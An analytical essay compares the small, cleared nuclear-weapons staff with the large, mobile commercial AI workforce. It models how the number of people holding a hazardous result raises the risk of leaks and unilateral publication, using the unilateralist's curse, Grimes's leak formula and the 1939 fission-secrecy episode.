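# Keeping Hazardous Research Secret: Small Cleared Weapons Staffs and the Large Commercial AI Workforce

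## Who holds the knowledge in weapons work and in AI

Governments have often tried to keep knowledge secret when it could help a person or a state do harm on a large scale. The best-known case is the design of nuclear weapons. Since the Second World War, the United States has restricted this knowledge to people whom the government has investigated and approved, and who work for it directly or through a contractor. By contrast, hundreds of thousands of people do research in artificial intelligence (AI), most of them for companies and universities. They publish papers, change employers and move between countries, and for nearly all of them, no official has ever decided what they may know.

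That difference makes secrecy about dangerous AI results harder to enforce, because a government can prosecute a cleared employee who talks but has much less power over an engineer at a private firm who has since gone home to another country. It probably also makes leaks more common, since every additional person who knows a secret can sell it, lose it or mention it to a friend. And it raises the chance that a single researcher, acting in good faith, decides the world should have the result and publishes it alone. How much each of these effects matters depends on how many people hold the knowledge, and common assumptions about that number are partly wrong for both fields.

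### Secrets on paper, in files and in heads

*Classification* is a government's decision that a piece of information is secret. A *security clearance* is its decision, after an investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. The Department of Energy, which owns the US nuclear weapons sites, runs its own clearance programme. Its order governing the programme, *Personnel Security* (2022), covers eligibility for access to classified information and to "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. The department grants two levels of clearance. Q is equivalent to Top Secret elsewhere in the government, and L is equivalent to Secret, according to ClearanceJobs (2018), a news and recruitment site for cleared workers.

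At either level, a cleared person may see only what the current task requires, a rule called *need to know*. *Compartmentalization* applies the same idea to a project by dividing the work so that few people see more than their own part. US law also gives nuclear weapons information its own category, *Restricted Data*, and treats it as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

Companies have to rely on the law of *trade secrets*, which protects valuable business information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner has no claim against an outsider who works out the same thing independently. In either field, a *holder* of hazardous knowledge is a person or group that has it and could pass it on. A *leak* is an unauthorized transfer of secret knowledge, whether to the public, a rival employer or a foreign state.

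An AI company has two kinds of secret to protect. *Model weights* are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without understanding how it was built. *Algorithmic insight* is knowledge of how to train or improve a model, and people can carry it in their heads. A company can encrypt a file, keep it on a few machines and log every attempt to copy it, but it has no comparable protection for insight. An engineer who joins a competitor can explain a training method without having taken any documents. However, the insight is worth little to a listener who lacks the skill and the chips to apply it.

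### The weapons complex: a large payroll around a small core

In both fields, it helps to count people in three nested groups: everyone on the payroll, the insiders with access to secret material, and a core who hold the critical knowledge.

Contractors employ most of the people who work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US warhead stockpile. In 2024, about 1,800 federal staff oversaw more than 55,000 contractor employees, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Defense Daily's *NNSA Plans To Tweak HR Processes After GAO Recommendations About Recruiting, Retention* reported that six contractors employed about 55,000 people. Salem's *NNSA Williams* (2026) reported that the agency planned to hire about 100 federal employees after earlier staffing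 losses. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts the agency's request for fiscal year 2027 at 1,992 full-time federal posts.

Roughly 97 in every 100 people in the weapons complex work for a contractor, and GAO describes its production and research sites as "contractor-run". Weapons scientists are therefore mostly private employees, like AI researchers, although they are often assumed to be civil servants. The state decides what is secret and who may see it, and private organisations hire the people, so private employment alone does not rule out government secrecy. Unlike AI companies, however, the weapons contractors have only one customer for this work, and a warhead designer who resigns has no lawful competitor outside the government's system to take the design to.

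The total of about 57,000 is also much larger than the number of weapons experts. It includes guards, machinists and administrators, and NNSA's duties include naval reactors and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The payroll of the weapons complex gives a better ceiling on the number of insiders than the widely quoted clearance figures do. The complex cannot have more than some 57,000 insiders among its own staff, and need-to-know rules keep nearly all of them from seeing the whole design of a warhead. The number of people with Q and L clearances would be the obvious measure, but the quoted figures cover the whole government. According to ClearanceJobs, about 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information early in fiscal year 2026, up from roughly 4.6 million in 2021. That total includes people with a valid clearance who are not in a job that uses it. If every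 employee of the weapons complex held a clearance, they would make up about one per cent of it.

Designers form the core, but neither the payroll nor the clearance totals show how many there are. The budget gives a rough idea of their share of the staff, though spending is a poor guide to headcount. Of the $27.44 billion that NNSA requested for weapons work in fiscal year 2027, the Congressional Research Service lists $4.57 billion, about a sixth, for the research and engineering programme that includes weapons design. Rebuilding production facilities was to take nearly twice as much. The research programme also pays for plutonium ageing studies and subcritical tests (experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction), so designers are probably much less than a sixth of the staff.

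The number of people who could design a new weapon that works may be smaller still. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists of science, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designers depend on judgement they acquire by working beside experienced colleagues, and that no document fully records it. On that view, a stolen blueprint reveals less than it seems to, because the core knowledge is held more by people than in papers. In the wartime programme, too, few of the very large workforce knew what they were making.

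### The AI field: a vast population and an uncertain core

No single payroll lists everyone who works in AI, so counts depend heavily on what is accepted as evidence that someone works in the field. The main figures come from two recent sources. *Research and Development* (2026) is a chapter of the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European policy institute Interface, draws on public job profiles.

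| Count | Source | Whom it covers | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries, September 2025 | Interface | Researchers and engineers, software and data staff, and people in adjacent jobs who know the subject | Workers inside China |
| 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 2025 | Stanford HAI | People with visible output, such as papers, data or models | People whose work never leaves the company |
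| 101,120 attendances at major AI conferences, 2025 | Stanford HAI | Attendance in person and online, with one person able to count several times | Everyone who stays away |
| 26,380 attendances at NeurIPS, the largest of those conferences, 2025 | Stanford HAI | As above, for one conference | As above |

In Germany, the size of the AI workforce depends heavily on the definition used. Stanford HAI counts 48,520 authors and inventors there. Interface counts a little over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers, some 75,000 software and data professionals, and nearly 25,000 people with a looser connection to the field. The researchers and engineers make up about one in seven of Interface's total. Most of the people included in a figure in the hundreds of thousands or millions therefore use or adapt known methods.

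The handling of China distorts both sources. The Stanford HAI ranking puts India second to the United States, with 50,460 authors and inventors, but it omits China because the data come from Zeki, a firm that identifies talent only outside China. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI credits China with 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024, against 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States, and with 74.2% of the AI patents granted that year. The true number of people who hold this knowledge is therefore larger than either source suggests, though neither has the data to show by how much, and the missing people live where American secrecy law has little reach.

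The Stanford HAI number is also an odd guide to secrecy because it is based on work that people have already released. It can leave out a researcher at a closed company who has published nothing for years, though that researcher may know more worth hiding than most conference speakers.

Insiders in AI are mainly the staff of the *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models. The two surveys do not separate them from everyone else in the field. Company headcounts would also be imprecise, since they include salespeople and lawyers, and most employees at a firm the size of Google have nothing to do with training models. The field has over a million workers, but a few organisations produce most of its leading systems. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the Stanford HAI data, 87 came from industry and one from academia, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42.

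Very few people at an AI lab probably have access to the raw model weights. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, sorts lab staff by what they could do with their access. Most would need only light screening. A smaller group queries unreleased models or tests them for dangerous abilities, and "the few" could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The article gives no headcount, and it argues for a policy that works better if the sensitive group is small. Still, the pattern is plausible for anything stored in a file, and it resembles the need-to-know rule in a weapons laboratory.

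The core is much harder to define for algorithmic insight, because anyone who works on training a model learns something about how to do it. The labs now seem to share less of this knowledge with outsiders. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four; in 2020 the two groups were about equal. Industry's contribution to the hundred most-cited AI papers also fell, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable models rose. Citations take time to build up, so the count for 2024 may still change. Together, the two trends are still consistent with a field in which the basic methods are widely known and the newest may be known to a few teams. They don't show how long a new method stays with those teams, which depends a good deal on where their members go next.

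### How much the holders move

Weapons programs lose people too. GAO found that NNSA had trouble keeping federal staff, partly because other agencies and private firms wanted the same skills. But the government chose whom to clear, and a clearance holder's duty of secrecy lasts after the job ends. AI companies in the United States hired their researchers from an international labour market before anyone proposed to treat the work as secret.

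About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Interface puts the share at 67% for top AI researchers at US institutions. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The second figure may be higher partly because it includes Americans with foreign degrees.

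Sources give different figures for the share of AI researchers who come from China. Just Security credits the think tank MacroPolo with finding that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers now work at US institutions. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers an earlier conference, the NeurIPS of December 2022, and reports that 47% of all top-tier researchers (roughly the best fifth of the field) were of Chinese origin, up from 29% in 2019. In the 2022 data, 38% was the Chinese share of top-tier researchers *working in the United States*, just ahead of Americans at 37%, as Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reported. These figures are consistent with MacroPolo's own text, which puts the two groups together at 75%.

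Just Security's version matches an unsigned web page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a site that uses MacroPolo's name. There are good reasons to distrust that page. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47% where the tracker page gives 38%. The tracker page also claims to have identified all the authors at three conferences that accepted more than 9,000 papers, but it counts only 4,622 people, which is too few even allowing for the industry authors it tried to exclude. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports 867 authors from a random sample of 186 papers. In MacroPolo's genuine figures, origin means the country of a person's undergraduate degree. The margin of error is 7% for the whole sample and wider for subgroups, so the one-point lead over Americans is too small to be meaningful.

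Chinese-trained people make up a far smaller share of the wider AI workforce. Interface found that their share in the United States was 7.7% in September 2025, down from 10.6% in April 2024. The 38% figure covers a different population and year, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a rule against Chinese-trained staff would affect leading research teams much more than the industry as a whole.

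Far fewer AI specialists now move to the United States than in 2017. Stanford HAI puts the fall at 89%, including a drop of 80% in the latest year. The accompanying chart plots net flow, or arrivals minus departures, so it also falls when more people leave. Net inflow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was down to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are twelve-month rolling averages and seem to be people per month; if so, even the peak amounted to fewer than 4,000 people a year, compared with a resident population of 220,520. The decline may therefore affect who joins the labs over the next decade, but it barely changes who works in them now.

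Interface reports from job-profile data that the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. The base is unclear, but this presumably means 6% of those who changed jobs, since 6% of all workers would be a very large outflow. Interface also finds more AI workers moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in its data. Among top-tier researchers, however, MacroPolo found that the share working outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, to 42%.

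Migration statistics don't count researchers who leave one American lab for another. In San Francisco and Seattle, a researcher can take a training method to a competitor without moving home. Interface counts 3.34 AI researchers and engineers for every 1,000 inhabitants of San Francisco and 2.81 in Seattle, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters.

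## How the number of holders affects leaks and unilateral publication

A researcher who explains a training method to a new employer increases the number of people who know it. Each new holder raises the risk of a leak and the risk that someone publishes the method in good faith. The two risks overlap when an employee publishes a secret in breach of a contract or clearance, but a university researcher who publishes their own discovery usually breaks no rule. Each risk has its own mathematical model, and in both models a chance of failure that is negligible for one person becomes serious in a large group.

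### When one yes is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) described the risk of good-faith publication. The *unilateralist's curse* arises when any one of several people can take an action alone, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. The action then happens more often than it should, because whoever views it most favourably decides.

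Their model starts with a true value, V, which is the net benefit of publication to everyone. Nobody knows V. Each of N holders forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low. A holder publishes if the estimate comes out above zero. When V is positive, this works well, since a useful result stays hidden only if every holder underrates it. When V is negative, one mistake is enough. Let p be the probability that a single holder mistakes a harmful publication for a beneficial one. The probability that all N hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them publishes is

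P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper that preceded the article, that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless there is a limit on how wrong a person can be and the harm exceeds it. If the harm equals one standard deviation of judgement error (roughly the size of a typical mistake), p is about 16%, and four holders are enough to make publication about as likely as not. Even very small groups are therefore not safe when the harm is debatable. In 1939 a handful of physicists tried to withhold results on nuclear fission, but their French colleague Frédéric Joliot refused to join them and the plan failed.

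Suppose instead that the harm is much more obvious, at three standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, p falls to about 0.13%, or one person in 740. The table shows how the group's risk rises with the number of holders. The last column gives the threshold, in place of zero, that each holder's estimate would have to exceed before they published to keep the group's risk at 5%.

| Holders | Chance that someone publishes | Bar that keeps the risk at 5% |
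|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | Zero is already strict enough |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.9 standard deviations above zero |
| 100,000 | Nearly certain | 1.9 standard deviations above zero |

A hundred thousand is less than half the number of AI authors and inventors that Stanford HAI counts in the United States, though only a fraction of those people would hold any one dangerous result. The last column is more encouraging than the middle one, because a hundredfold increase in holders raises the bar for publishing by only one standard deviation. In a large group, a higher bar also blocks few truly useful results, since there are many holders who might be enthusiastic enough to publish them. But the bar works only if nearly every holder adopts it, and each needs some idea of how many others there are.

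Bostrom and colleagues also calculated the threshold for publishing that best balances harmful publications against missed good ones. They assumed that good and bad initiatives are equally common and that the true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. The best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations with two holders and 1 with four, so a rational person should become much more cautious as soon as anyone else can act.

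### Holding back, with and without knowing the others

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a *principle of conformity* as a remedy. People who could act alone for the common good should become less ready to do so, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. The principle also covers vetoes, since one person who can block a good project creates the same problem in reverse. They described three ways to follow it, which differ in how much the holders must know about one another.

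The most direct way to reduce the risk of unilateral publication is for holders to share their data and reasoning and try to reach a common view before anyone acts. This requires them to know who the other holders are, and in secret work the discussion itself may spread the hazardous information. Holders may also still disagree once they have all the facts.

Holders who can't talk to each other can still correct their own estimates of whether to publish, much as experienced bidders do at auctions. The winner of an auction is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. A holder's decision to publish changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against it, so she should estimate the value of publishing given that all the others thought it too dangerous. To do this, she needs to know roughly how many other holders there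 are, but she doesn't need to contact them. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could do the calculation.

An online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, extended this reasoning with a standard model of jury voting. Each holder gets a private impression, good or bad, that is right with some fixed probability. If they all acted on their impressions, a holder with a good impression would realize that her choice mattered only if everyone else had a bad one, and she would stay silent. But if everyone reasons like that, the silence of the others carries no information, and she should trust her own impression. The solution is for holders with a good impression to publish only some of the time.

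With 15 holders, each right 75% of the time, the essay calculates that a holder whose first impression is favorable should publish only about 15% of the time. Its formulas then give a 43% chance that someone publishes a harmful result, compared with 99% if everyone follows first impressions. They also give an 18% chance that a good result never appears. As the number of holders grows without limit, the risk of a harmful publication stays near 42%. So the unilateralist's curse depends on people acting naively, as Bostrom and colleagues said. But even perfect reasoning in isolation does much worse than a majority vote, which would be wrong less than 2% of the time with 15 such holders.

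Holders can also defer to a group decision, even when they think it is wrong. They can follow existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone, which requires no contact among them, or hold a majority vote, which requires a good deal of contact. Alternatively, each can imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if a majority would probably agree. Bostrom and colleagues cite two cases in which biologists did something similar. American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year, and a group of journals later agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused.

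Deference has weaknesses that matter especially for secrets. National law can restrain people within a country, but the same problem arises between countries, because the most permissive government decides for all of them. A vote limited to people who can publish also excludes nearly everyone who would bear the harm, and the organizers can't brief more voters without revealing the secret. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggested that holders could imagine how informed outsiders would vote, but each holder would again be relying on his or her own guess.

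The director of a weapons laboratory can convene the people who know a design because the laboratory has a list of them. Nobody has a list of everyone who knows an algorithmic insight that has spread through several companies, so those people can't be convened to decide together whether to publish it. Each of them can only follow existing rules, imagine how the others would vote, or choose to be cautious.

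### How well the assumptions fit research

The model treats each holder's error as independent, but researchers read the same papers, train in the same departments and listen to the same senior figures, so they will tend to overlook the same dangers. Suppose that shared influences account for half of the variation in their errors. In the three-standard-deviation example, the risk with 1,000 holders then falls from 74% to about 17%, the same as for 140 independent holders. With 100,000 holders, the risk is about 55%, the same as for 600 independent holders. The remaining failures are harder to catch, however, because when the shared influences favour publication, nearly everyone makes the same mistake and neither discussion nor a vote will help.

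The assumption of pure altruism, by contrast, understates the risk. Publication brings researchers jobs and prestige, and a holder who expects a rival to publish soon has less reason to wait. If such rewards shift the average judgement towards publication by one standard deviation, p in the example rises from 0.13% to 2.3%, and the risk in a group of ten rises from 1.3% to about 21%. With 1,000 holders, publication is almost certain. Bostrom and colleagues left self-interest out of the model to show that the curse can arise without it, but they noted that science now awards honours for originality and for being first.

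People may also disagree because they want different things or tolerate different risks. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on business strategy, gives an example in which a group considers a bet that either wins or loses 10 at given odds. The group accepts only if the chance of winning is at least 73% when all members must agree, but an 11% chance is enough when only one member must. These figures depend on the preferences chosen for the example. Everyone in it judges the odds correctly, so sharing information would solve only part of the problem.

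The model also assumes that every holder is equally able to act, but access to secret material is usually uneven. N should therefore leave out holders who couldn't release anything usable, but include outsiders who are close to finding the same thing. An organization may not know that these outsiders exist.

### What people do when they can act alone

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adjust for the unilateralist's curse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios from professional life, while in others members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could force the outcome had the same goal, but each had different information about whether the action would serve it.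 One of the paper's real examples is the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. A single team synthesized its genome and published it when other researchers might have refrained.

The researchers found that participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Participants also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes didn't act even when acting seemed worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, and people acted too often overall. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

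One of the games shows the effect of group size. A prize lies in one of two boxes, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member receives a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and decides how reliable a hint must be before acting on it. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, written for a course at the Santa Fe Institute, simulates this game with behaviour fitted to the original data. In groups of three playing for one cent, the simulated players set a threshold of about 76%, close to the best threshold of about 75%. In groups of 100, they set it at 78%, but the best threshold is 98%. A prize of one dollar raises the players' threshold by about four percentage points.

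These thresholds are Baldava's approximations, and a group of 100 may be larger than any that Lewis and colleagues tested. If they are roughly right, people behave sensibly in very small groups but barely respond as the group grows. That would favour a handful of weapons designers, who know one another and what is at stake, over a field whose members can't see how many others hold the same result. However, games played for a dollar and answers to written scenarios may not predict how people make decisions that could make or end a career.

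### Has acting alone mostly been good?

Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many advances came from dissidents whom most contemporaries opposed. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would probably have voted against releasing them. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues found it embarrassing that, under the principle, Galileo seemingly should have obeyed the Church.

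They replied that successes may be more memorable than failures. They also suggested that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight. If so, removing it would do harm wherever people are still too deferential. Humanity may also have been lucky. The working paper compares the history of science to one long bet on innovation, with many people taking the same side, so a run of good outcomes is weaker evidence than it looks. The article adds that scientists are now rewarded for independence that was once punished, so the counterweight may no longer be needed.

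Another essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes the objection more strongly. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would hold them back further. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. A reader's comment below the essay adds that a majority means little if most of its members take their opinions from one authority. Another comment questions whether the Pentagon Papers fit the model, since many of the people who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed.

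The essay makes an exception for weapons technology, arguing that people already understand its dangers and that well-meaning individuals add little to them. This argument seems more convincing for warhead designs than for AI methods, because AI researchers disagree sharply about which results are dangerous. Its heroic examples are also mostly people who exposed wrongdoing or corrected an error, and few released a technique that others could use to cause harm.

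Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He thought institutions often deal with the problem even if nobody has heard of it. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he said future AI fits all three categories. Publication is a harder case than the malaria drug, because nobody can withdraw a published method from the people who have read it.

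### How leaks build up over time

Good-faith publication requires a decision, while a leak can happen by accident. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of leaks to show that plots involving thousands of people, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. The mathematics applies to legitimate secrets too. Here p has a different meaning: it is the probability that one person gives the secret away in a given year. With N people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks occur independently and that a single one is enough to end the secret. The probability that the secret is out after t years is then

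L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where exp is the exponential function. The same model appears in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which spells out that a leak may be an inadvertent release of documents or the deliberate act of a whistle-blower.

Grimes's lowest estimate of p is 4.09 in a million. At that rate, a secret with 2,000 holders has about an 8% chance of leaking within ten years, and one with 200,000 holders has more than a 99% chance. To keep the ten-year risk below 5%, a project could admit at most 1,257 people. If anything, the formula understates the risk for very large groups, because it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year.

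The formula also assumes that the number of holders stays constant. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes acknowledged that the original equations were wrong for groups that change in size and replaced them with a version that adds up the risk year by year, leaving the calculation for constant groups unchanged. In the new version, the accumulated chance of a leak can never fall, whereas in some of his original graphs it fell as conspirators died off.

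The corrected version is the right one for staff who change jobs, because they take their knowledge with them. Suppose 1,000 people at a company know a secret, and each year 200 of them leave and 200 new people learn it. After ten years, 3,000 people have known it. At Grimes's lowest rate, the ten-year risk is about 8%, compared with 4% if the original 1,000 had all stayed. A weapons laboratory has the same problem with its retired staff, though the law still binds them to secrecy.

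All of these percentages depend on p, and the evidence for p is weak. Grimes derived it from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study in which officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out. To keep p low, he counted whole staffs as the people who knew, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. If only one in a hundred of those employees knew about PRISM, the same method gives a p a hundred times higher.

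The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives a p about 60 times greater than the PRISM case. At that rate, 2,000 holders would have a 98% chance of a leak within ten years, compared with 8% at the PRISM rate. Grimes's range of estimates is therefore too wide to show whether a secret shared by that many people would probably be kept.

Selection biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The sample includes only secrets that were exposed, so its leak rate is probably too high for secrets in general. Grimes accepted that this might be so but thought his cautious choices outweighed it. Nobody can check, because the number of well-kept secrets is unknown. All three cases also involved serious wrongdoing, which gives insiders a reason to speak that a weapons designer or an AI engineer may not have. The data also cover only public exposure, so they would miss a spy who quietly passed a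 design to another government, which may be the worst kind of leak for hazardous research. The comparison between 2,000 and 200,000 holders is a fair guide to how risk grows with numbers, but neither percentage is a forecast.

### Lowering p and lowering N

When the risk is small, it is roughly p times N in both models, and also times the number of years for leaks. An organization with a hundred times as many holders therefore has the same risk only if each holder is about a hundred times less likely to leak or publish.

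Vetting and penalties can lower p, the chance that any one holder discloses the work. An investigation before hiring can turn up debts, foreign ties or a record of carelessness, all of which can indicate a risk of leaks. It is less useful against good-faith publication, because a conscientious person with an unusual opinion has nothing to hide. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, had a high-level clearance. Penalties can deter that kind of person too. If the fear of prison shifts everyone's judgement by one standard deviation against publication, the risk with 1,000 holders in the earlier example falls from 74% to about 3%.

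That calculation assumes that everyone faces the penalty. If 50 of the 1,000 holders live abroad and face no penalty, the total risk is about 9%, and those 50 contribute more of it than the other 950 combined. In a field whose members move between countries, the few people the law can't reach can affect the risk more than the severity of the penalty does.

Compartmentalization reduces N. If a project of 1,000 people is organized so that only 50 know enough to publish the result, the risk in the example drops from 74% to between 6% and 7%, even if the people themselves don't change. But fewer colleagues can then notice a mistake, and holders who don't know who else has the secret can't consult them about it. Compartmentalization also doesn't affect outsiders who can work out the result, like the programmers who in 2019 rebuilt GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first declined to release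 in full.

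## The physicists' attempt to withhold fission research, 1939–1942

In early 1939 nobody was in charge of research on nuclear fission, so it could not have been compartmentalized. Physicists studied fission in university and institute laboratories in several countries and routinely published their results. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, note that the American state had almost no framework for secrecy until the 1940s. Anyone who wanted to keep a result secret had to persuade the other physicists directly.

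The discovery of fission was already public. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found in Germany that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced the discovery at a Washington conference on 26 January 1939, according to a timeline by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Physicists did not yet know whether each split released more neutrons, called secondary neutrons. If it released enough of them, they would split further nuclei in a *chain reaction*, which might be used to power a city or to build a bomb that could destroy one.

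### Szilard's appeals

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the participants' papers and interviews, describes a plan he sent to Oxford in 1935. Nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

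By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he approached Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about keeping fission research secret. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

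On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris with a tentative request for secrecy. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he said that the physicists in New York had reached no conclusion about withholding papers, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. They had made no agreement to withhold their results, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

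Fermi's team and Szilard's had meanwhile found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and arranged for the journal to hold the papers. Bostrom and colleagues later recommended this kind of deference to a vote.

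When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also expected Joliot to agree to withhold his results eventually, since otherwise the Americans would see Joliot's work without sharing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department.

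While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to organize a wider agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Halban with a proposal. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. The table lists the main groups that Szilard's circle approached, according to Weart and Szilard.

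| Group | Results on neutrons from fission | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | Secondary neutrons, about two per fission | Delayed its papers while Pegram decided |
| Joliot's team, Paris | Secondary neutrons, number not yet published | Refused |
| Carnegie Institution, Washington | Only the few neutrons that appear seconds after fission | Promised to withhold future papers |
| Maurice Goldhaber, University of Illinois | None of his own, but he knew Columbia's | Pledged secrecy |
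| Niels Bohr's institute, Copenhagen | None | Bohr agreed, though he doubted it would work |
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, Britain | None | Agreed to support the plan |

Only two of these groups had done the decisive experiment. Both Fermi and the French believed that laboratories everywhere were working on it, so they greatly overestimated how many others might publish first.

### Why the French refused

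Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February that Richard Roberts had detected neutrons at the Carnegie Institution. But Roberts had seen only *delayed neutrons*, which the fragments give off after a nucleus splits and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. A later release had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming Roberts's. Szilard explained the difference by cable and asked again. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true value of about 2.5, and the journal published it on 22 April.

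Joliot gave what he said were his only reasons in a letter to Szilard dated 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand the case for delay, but that people outside Szilard's circle were also working on the subject, and that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy fission might release. He accepted the principle of an agreement, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

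According to Weart, Joliot's collaborators later recalled other reasons for his decision. They remembered that Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and that the team feared losing both credit and money for nuclear power research if somebody else published first. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees backed. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate among four countries without reaching Germany. Joliot had an obvious reason not to mention priority in a letter to a competitor, but his colleagues were recalling the decision decades later, so it is hard to say how much priority influenced him.

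Pegram soon decided that Columbia should publish too. Szilard attributed this partly to a misunderstanding. On a visit to Illinois, Rabi had found that Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and he concluded that the secret was out. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber about them under a promise of secrecy. The organizers had also worked so quietly that Pegram didn't know how many laboratories had agreed to wait, or how close the pact was to succeeding.

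The second French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

### How well the unilateralist's curse fits

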